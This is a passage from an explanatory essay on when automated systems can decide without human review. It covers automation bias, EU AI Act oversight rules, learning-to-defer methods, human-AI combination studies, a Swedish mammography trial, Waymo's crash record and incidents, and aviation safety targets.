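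A loss of attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it, and The Hospitalist quotes two of them as seeing "a genuine change in behavior". They also cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected support from AI. A hospital could test this by switching the AI off for several weeks, since attention should recover sooner than a lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

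### Laws that require human oversight

Lawmakers often require a human supervisor anyway. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Most systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the rule could cover the bank's formula if the baker applied in her own name. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

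These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people often cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies blame front-line workers for the results. He would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

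The evidence gives Green considerable support. Telling supervisors about automation bias does not give them more time, better information or a reason to expect an error in the next file. Even if a developer provides a clear manual and a stop button, and the bank appoints a trained officer with full authority, the officer might still approve nearly every mistake. That doesn't mean the bank should remove the officer, who may still notice when the whole system breaks down. Most bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm, but the hotline workers caught some of their algorithm's errors, so institutions need to test whether oversight helps in each setting.

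The bank could measure how well its officers catch errors by planting 50 files with wrong recommendations among several thousand real ones, with safeguards to stop any planted decision from taking effect. If the officers catch ten, the bank knows they stop only about a fifth of that kind of error. Planting too many errors would cause another problem. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

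### Training, rotation and design

Supporters of human oversight can reply that supervisors often fail because organisations prepare them badly. Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault nobody has foreseen, but trainers can teach general problem-solving strategies. After the Air France crash, the French investigators likewise recommended changes to pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design.

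Seeing automation fail during training seems to help people supervise it. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people trained this way checked an automated aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards, but were still at risk of following a wrong recommendation.

Some evidence also supports rotating people between monitoring a task and doing it themselves. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy briefly returned an automated monitoring task to people, who were then better at noticing automation failures. The colonoscopy study is a reason for caution, because its doctors alternated between days with and without AI and still found fewer adenomas.

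Designers can make a system easier to supervise by making its failures obvious and displaying what it is trying to achieve. Where people must check individual decisions, Bainbridge thought the computer should make those decisions by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. The nuclear simulator study suggests that automation can keep experienced crews informed, at least while it is working. In the 2014 meta-analysis, better displays did not clearly reduce the trade-off, but there were too few studies to rule out a benefit.

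Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning ahead more during emergencies with the aircraft, but less when outside conditions were abnormal. The researchers suggested that the autopilot gave pilots time to deal with a fault in the aircraft, but presumably handled abnormal outside conditions for them.

All of this costs money, and better automation does not reduce the cost. If a system fails only once in ten years, its operators get almost no practice from their normal work, so they need regular training to be ready for a failure. Bainbridge therefore thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable,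 she thought they should not build the plant.

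## Can a system decide the routine cases and hand over the rest?

A bank can let the formula decide most files and give the rest to its officers, an arrangement known as deferral. The officers then decide a few files themselves instead of looking for rare mistakes in thousands that the formula has already decided. Whether this works depends on which files the formula hands over and how well the officers decide them.

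### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when a pattern recognition system, such as one that reads printed letters, should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule in terms of penalties. The system should decide a case unless the expected penalty for an error is higher than the penalty for declining.

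Suppose a wrong loan decision costs the bank $100 and an officer's review costs $10. If officers never made mistakes, the bank should let the formula decide whenever the formula's chance of error is below 10 percent, because the expected cost of an error is then less than the cost of a review.

But officers do make mistakes. If they are wrong about 5 percent of the files they receive, each handover costs $10 for the review and an expected $5 for errors. The formula should then decide whenever its chance of error is below 15 percent. If the officers are wrong about 20 percent, a handover costs $30 and the limit rises to 30 percent. In general, the formula should decide when:

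formula's chance of error < reviewer's error rate + (cost of a review / cost of an error)

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same kind of cost, with one part that depends on the expert's errors and a fixed part for consulting the expert.

The right limit depends on how often officers are wrong about the files they actually receive. Officers who are wrong about 5 percent of all applications may be wrong about 20 percent of the difficult ones. A bank that used the overall figure would set the limit at 15 percent instead of 30 and hand over too many files to officers.

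Suppose that of 1,000 applications, the formula has a 2 percent chance of error on each of 800, a 12 percent chance on each of 150 and a 35 percent chance on each of 50. The table shows the total cost of errors and reviews.

| Who decides | Officers wrong about 5% of the files they receive | Officers wrong about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The formula decides everything | $5,150 | $5,150 |
| Officers decide the hardest 50 | $4,150 | $4,900 |
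| Officers decide the hardest 200 | $4,600 | $7,600 |

Handing over the hardest 50 files is best in both columns, but weak reviewers reduce the saving from $1,000 to $250. If the bank gives those reviewers 200 files, it does worse than it would with no reviewers.

Chow also showed that a system's error rate can be calculated from how often it declines to answer at each limit. If the bank raises the limit from 10 to 12 percent, the share of files it hands over might fall from 20 to 15 percent. The formula then decides another 5 percent of files, each with about an 11 percent chance of error, which adds between five and six errors per 1,000 applications. The bank can work this out before it knows who will repay, if the formula's probabilities are right.

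### When confidence misleads

The estimated probabilities are often wrong, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and handovers. The paper proposes a separate limit for each type of answer, so a bank might use one limit for approvals and another for refusals.

The bank can also use confidence to choose which files to hand over only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Probabilities can be right on average without meeting this condition, and some recent language models do poorly on it.

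Unfamiliar cases cause a different problem. Many formulas turn a score into a probability, and the further the score is from the cut-off, the closer the probability gets to certainty. If a clerk types an extra zero in an applicant's income, the figure may be higher than any in the data used to build the formula. But the score will be far above the cut-off, so the formula will approve the loan with almost complete confidence.

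The baker's score of 580 is only 20 points below the cut-off. A bank that hands over files near the cut-off would send hers to an officer, who could then read her note about the hospital stay. If she had been ill for longer and scored 480, her refusal would have counted as high-confidence and nobody would have read the note. A broken-leg case can have any score, so the bank needs reasons besides low confidence to hand over a file, such as a note from the applicant or an income outside the range of its past data.

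### Following whoever is more confident

If the formula's decision and an officer's decision each come with a confidence level, following the one with the higher confidence can make the bank's decisions worse, even when both confidence levels match actual success rates.

Suppose the formula's confidence is 80 percent in every file, and it is right about 80 percent of them. The officer reports 90 percent confidence in half of the files and 70 percent in the other half, and is right that often in each half, so the officer's overall accuracy is also 80 percent. The bank follows the officer on the first half and the formula on the second. But the formula may be right about every file in the first half and only 60 percent of those in the second. The bank would be right about 90 percent of the first half and 60 percent of the second, or 75 percent overall, which is worse than using either the officer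 or the formula alone.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that this problem is general. Any fixed rule for turning the parties' stated probabilities into a decision can do worse than every party alone, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The theorem does not rule out an arrangement in which one party steps in only for obvious cases, but high confidence alone does not make a case obvious.

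The bank can solve this problem by recording how often the formula and the officer are each right about the same files. It will then find that it should follow the formula on the first half and the officer on the second, which would make it right 85 percent of the time.

### Learning when to defer

Computer scientists have developed ways for a system to learn from data which cases to hand over. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a system with a classifier, which decides cases, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or an expert should decide. To train it, a bank would need old files that record the facts, the correct answer and an officer's decision. If all errors are equally bad and reviews are free, the system should hand over a file when the officer is more likely to be right than the classifier.

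The method treats "hand over" as one more answer, alongside "will repay" and "will default". For each file, training raises the score of the correct answer, and also raises the score of "hand over" if the officer was right. Suppose 70 percent of one kind of applicant repay, and officers predict correctly in 80 percent of these cases because they can read notes the system doesn't have. The scores then settle in proportion to 0.7 for "will repay", 0.3 for "will default" and 0.8 for "hand over". Dividing each by their total of 1.8 gives 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Hand over" has the highest score, so the file goes to an officer.

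A bank could instead train the formula first, estimate the officers' accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can fail when the model is too simple to fit every case. In their example, an expert is always right about the larger of two groups, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. A model trained alone fits a compromise between the groups and does badly on both. Training that takes the expert's record into account can fit the line to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Similarly, a bank's formula might predict shop loans better if it no longer had to fit restaurant loans, which the officers already judge well.

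Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on tasks such as classifying images and detecting offensive language, but some of their experts were simulated. Real officers' error rates vary. If their skills fade, the bank will need to measure their errors again and change the limit. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who change over time. Officers also don't have time to judge every old file. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method that allows for missing expert decisions and controls how much work each expert receives.

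### People who receive advice

In most experiments with people and AI, the AI has given advice instead of deciding some cases and deferring the rest to people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

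The table shows the average differences in standard deviations, a unit that allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice therefore helped people, but where the AI was better than they were, it would usually have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same experimental design for several tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 percent accurate, people alone were 55 percent accurate, and people with the AI's advice were 69 percent accurate. In classifying birds, the AI was again 73 percent accurate, but people were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent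 accurate with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The comparison with the better of the two is demanding because the researchers picked the better performer after seeing the results, whereas an organisation has to choose beforehand. Luck also raises the score of whichever comes out ahead, which makes the combination look somewhat worse.

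Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, the combination beat the better of the two alone by 0.22 on average, but the 95 percent confidence interval (−0.42 to 0.87) was far too wide to show a gain.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Combinations did relatively better in studies where people and AI divided the work. However, those studies may have differed in other ways, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step.

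### Radiologists with and without AI

An experiment with radiologists helps explain why good advice can fail to improve decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients, and randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

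The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain. Radiologists also took about 4 percent longer with the predictions. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

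Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own evidence, and mistakenly treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30 percent chance that this patient has it. The AI's estimate is also 30 percent. If the AI's estimate is based on separate evidence, the correct combined estimate is about 62 percent. But if it is based only on the same shadow, the estimate should stay at 30 percent. In that case, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, but gives it only a quarter of the weight such evidence would deserve, will arrive at about 38 percent, which is further from the right answer than the radiologist's original estimate.

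The researchers then calculated who should decide each case for one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone, because a radiologist's time costs more than the mistakes it would prevent. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction.

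This was a calculation from the experiment's data, and nobody tested the arrangement on patients. Radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were receiving only cases that were difficult for the AI. The AI came from research published in 2019, and a newer system that could read clinical histories might remove some of the radiologists' advantage.

### Why assigning cases can work better than advice

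When an AI only gives advice, a person who gives too little weight to its confident, usually correct answers will replace some of the correct ones with wrong ones. Its uncertain predictions may do little except confuse the person. Dividing the cases between them avoids both problems, because the AI decides the cases it is confident about and the person decides the rest without seeing its predictions.

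The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 X-rays. The AI is confident about 800 of them and uncertain about 200.

| Who decides | Accuracy when AI is confident | Accuracy when AI is uncertain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 60% | 88.0% |
| Radiologist alone | 88% | 75% | 85.4% |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's prediction | 91% | 72% | 87.2% |
| AI if confident, otherwise radiologist alone | 95% | 75% | 91.0% |

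Advice makes the radiologist more accurate overall but still less accurate than the AI, which is the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. Assignment is more accurate than either one alone. The radiologist also reads only 200 X-rays, so noise is limited to those cases. But if the radiologist were no better than the AI on the uncertain cases, assignment would be no more accurate than the AI alone.

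In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) directly tested ways of assigning cases to people or an AI, using an online experiment where people judged whether statements were true. They first measured how accurate people were at each level of the AI's confidence, and used this to predict the results of five arrangements. When they tried all five, each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's assessment. Hiding the assessment made no detectable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases.

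The AI in that experiment was GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would leave people with a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements. The result would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The participants had no special training in fact-checking. Better AI may not reduce reviewers' value as quickly when they know things the AI doesn't, as the radiologists with clinical histories did.

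### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening, tested a similar approach in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the system used a risk score to send each mammogram to one radiologist or two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial cannot separate the effect of choosing how many radiologists read each mammogram from the effect of marking those areas.

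With AI support, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent and screening detected 29 percent more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

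| Result | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12 percent reduction. But the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and they narrowly succeeded.

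The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78 percent. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, but detecting them still raises sensitivity. The rate of interval cancers is therefore a better guide to whether AI-supported screening misses fewer dangerous cancers.

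In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial is good evidence that an AI can decide which mammograms need a second reader, but much weaker evidence for letting it decide the low-risk ones without a radiologist, because the radiologist may have caught cancers that the AI had scored as low risk.

### Checking the confident decisions

If a bank lets its formula decide the routine files alone, nobody will see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The bank can look for them by sending officers a random sample of those files without showing them the formula's decision. If the formula decides 800 files a day, a 2 percent sample is 16 files, which would cost $160 a day at $10 a review. The officers would keep some practice with ordinary applications, and the bank would learn how often they are right about routine files.

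The sample would also show how often officers disagree with the formula, but only repayment can show who was right. The bank can wait to see whether approved loans are repaid. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, it would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the formula had confidently refused, and accept that some will default.

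## How much evidence justifies removing the human decision-maker?

A bank that lets a formula decide routine loan applications still has officers to decide the others. The bank needs stronger evidence to remove the officers altogether, because nobody will be left to notice when the formula goes wrong. How much evidence it needs depends mostly on how much harm a failure would do. A few thousand past decisions may be enough for small loans, but no manufacturer could test-fly an airliner for long enough to prove that it meets its safety target.

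### What makes a comparison fair

The bank could randomly assign half of its applications to the formula and half to officers, then compare the losses from each half after a few years. Without random assignment, a formula that received only the easy files would look better than it is. The bank also has to learn the outcomes for both halves, including whether some of the people it refused would have repaid.

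When the bank compares the formula with its officers, the officers should work as they normally do, with their usual information, colleagues and time pressure. If the bank instead compares the formula with an officer who never gets tired, it may reject a formula that would reduce its losses. It may also replace people who were doing better than the formula if it makes them decide without the notes they usually read.

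The evidence has to cover the cost of errors as well as their number, because some errors cost much more than others. Suppose officers make 150 mistakes in 10,000 loans, the formula makes 100, and each mistake costs $1,000. The formula saves $50,000. But if it also approves one $200,000 loan to a fraudster whom any officer would have turned away, the bank is $150,000 worse off. Failures like this may be too rare to appear in a trial of 10,000 loans.

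### The rule of three

A system that has never failed in testing may still fail later. If each trial has the same independent chance of failure *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*^(−*np*), so *np* must equal −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The 95 percent upper limit is therefore:

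*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 loans without a serious mistake, the formula could still make one in every 100 loans. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million, the bank would need about 300 million loans with no serious mistakes. If there were one mistake, the bank would need about 474 million loans.

The rule depends on the trials resembling future cases. A thousand loans made in a calm year provide little evidence about how the formula would perform in a recession, and running one file through the formula a thousand times counts as a single trial.

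*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. About 1.09 people were then dying on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

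Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, would take much longer. The standard deviation of a count of *k* deaths is about √*k*, so 1.96/√*k* must equal 0.2, which gives about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety. In 2016, Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

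In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags. He read from the researchers' graph that 1 million miles of driving could be enough to show that a car crashes no more often than a human driver. But a low crash rate implies a low death rate only if the crashes are no more severe than those of human drivers. A car that avoided most minor crashes but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at high speed could pass Bishop's test and still kill more people than human drivers do.

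*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later message on the list, objects that Kalra and Paddock considered only a car's mileage. Engineers take many precautions before a car's first trip, so they already have some confidence in it, and safe driving adds to that confidence. Their initial confidence can reduce the number of miles needed to show that the car is safe, but only if they had good reasons for it.

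### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven far enough for researchers to compare its injury rates with those of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the figures below, which count its vehicles in each kind of crash per million miles, regardless of fault.

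| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo takes its own crash data from reports that federal regulators require, and lets anyone download it. The human crash rates come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, made the same kind of comparison using 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving.

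Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. Another objection is that Waymo's cars often travel empty, so there is nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

The figure for serious injuries is less precise. It implies 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it can't get the police report in time. If three crashes were left out, counting them would lower the reduction to 90 percent.

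Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed under Kalra and Paddock's national rate, even if none had involved a death.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The researchers kept only those a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22 percent of the 736 crashes they examined. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

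The results varied widely between cities. Waymo had 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own comparison shows 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because they cover different crashes and periods, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on what researchers count.

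IIHS still relied on Waymo for the number of miles driven. Companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and Waymo's competitors don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Without mileage, a growing fleet can seem to be getting more dangerous just because its total number of crashes rises. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per mile was falling.

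### Which human driver?

Waymo compares its cars with all the drivers in an area, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That comparison suits a city that wants to know what would happen if robotaxis replaced average traffic. A sober, attentive person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi needs a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 64 percent lower than theirs, instead of the 82 percent lower it is than the average. The real figure is unknown because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

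In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before it hit her. The company used its own model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

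In the model, the human driver is also going 17 miles an hour when the child appears. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier, because there were other children and a crossing guard nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into how the cars are meant to behave around schools when children arrive and leave. Comparing only reaction times would not show whether the car should already have been driving more slowly.

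### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in the road.

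This kind of human backup can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars each ask one question an hour, and ten helpers can each answer 120 an hour, which leaves them time to spare. If a power cut makes each car ask a question after every six minutes of driving, the helpers can still give only 1,200 answers an hour, or one per car every 40 minutes. Each car will then wait about 34 minutes for every six minutes it drives.

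Waymo told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area that afternoon and evening. The cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. The summary also reports that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

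San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Emergency staff had trouble reaching the company and in at least one case waited on hold for 53 minutes, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that helpers may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car separately.

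Almost none of this would affect a crash rate, which doesn't include cars that stop in front of a fire engine without crashing. Even if the power cut had caused five extra injury crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would still round to 82 percent. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the regulator that the effect on emergency services was difficult to measure. A full comparison would also have to count the people who abandoned or misdirected their own cars that day, which nobody seems to have done.

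Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, and the cars can then cross dark intersections without requesting human confirmation. This change should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check during a power cut. It may not help in an earthquake, when the roads could be unsafe.

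### School buses and freeways

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop sign. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August. Waymo had already programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, so it sometimes calculated that a stopped car was blocking the bus and should move.

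The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour but no collisions, so the fault had no effect on its crash rate. Even a fault that caused crashes might not have been detectable in that rate. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, and the faulty software was in wide use for about eight weeks. At Waymo's usual rate, we would expect about 11 injury crashes in that time. If the release had made them 30 percent more frequent, there would have been about 14, a difference that chance alone often produces.

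In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief said the company was confident its cars behaved better around school buses than people, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. At the time, Waymo had at least two dozen violations. These counts don't show which is safer, because people drive past many more school buses. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

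Waymo installed a fix in November 2025, but violations continued, and one of them shows how human backup can introduce an error. Federal investigators' preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote employee in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

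Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. A company can therefore correct a real fault in every car within two weeks and still not solve the whole problem.

Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively few miles. On 11 November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones. In one incident, three Waymo cars entered the same closed section of highway, which shows how cars running identical software can make the same error. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over similar problems, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks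 Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the fix for closed lanes. Waymo said the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

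By Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, and these failures would have had to cause a great deal of unrecorded harm to outweigh that. The figures justify letting the cars drive on ordinary streets in cities like the ones where they already operate, but not extending them to freeways or assuming that a city can do without people who are able to move them.

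### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States set a much stricter standard. They require any combination of technical failures that would probably destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance defines as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. They also require that no single failure have that result.

By the rule of three, showing through experience that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need 750 years. Manufacturers therefore have to use the aircraft's design as evidence. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft can fly with either, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

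This argument depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If just 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables both, the aircraft will lose both about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times too often. One such cause is ice that blocks several speed probes at once, as probably happened on Air France flight 447. Engineers must therefore look for shared causes as well as test each part.

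Manufacturers and airlines have also considered using fewer pilots, for example by leaving one at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), completed in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. It cited risks including a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of one pilot's checks on the other, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up.

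Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours. A second pilot can take over immediately if they are already at the controls, but if they are resting, the aircraft has to detect the problem, keep flying safely and wake them. To meet a target of one disaster in a billion hours, all of this would have to work at least 999 times out of 1,000, including when something else has gone wrong with the aircraft.

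EASA's study found that there was not yet enough evidence that flights with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flights with two, though it didn't show that they would crash more often. Airlines already have an excellent record with two pilots, so it is reasonable to expect the people who want to remove one to prove that doing so is safe.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for this damage without a clinician reading the images. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs aren't clear enough, it gives no result.

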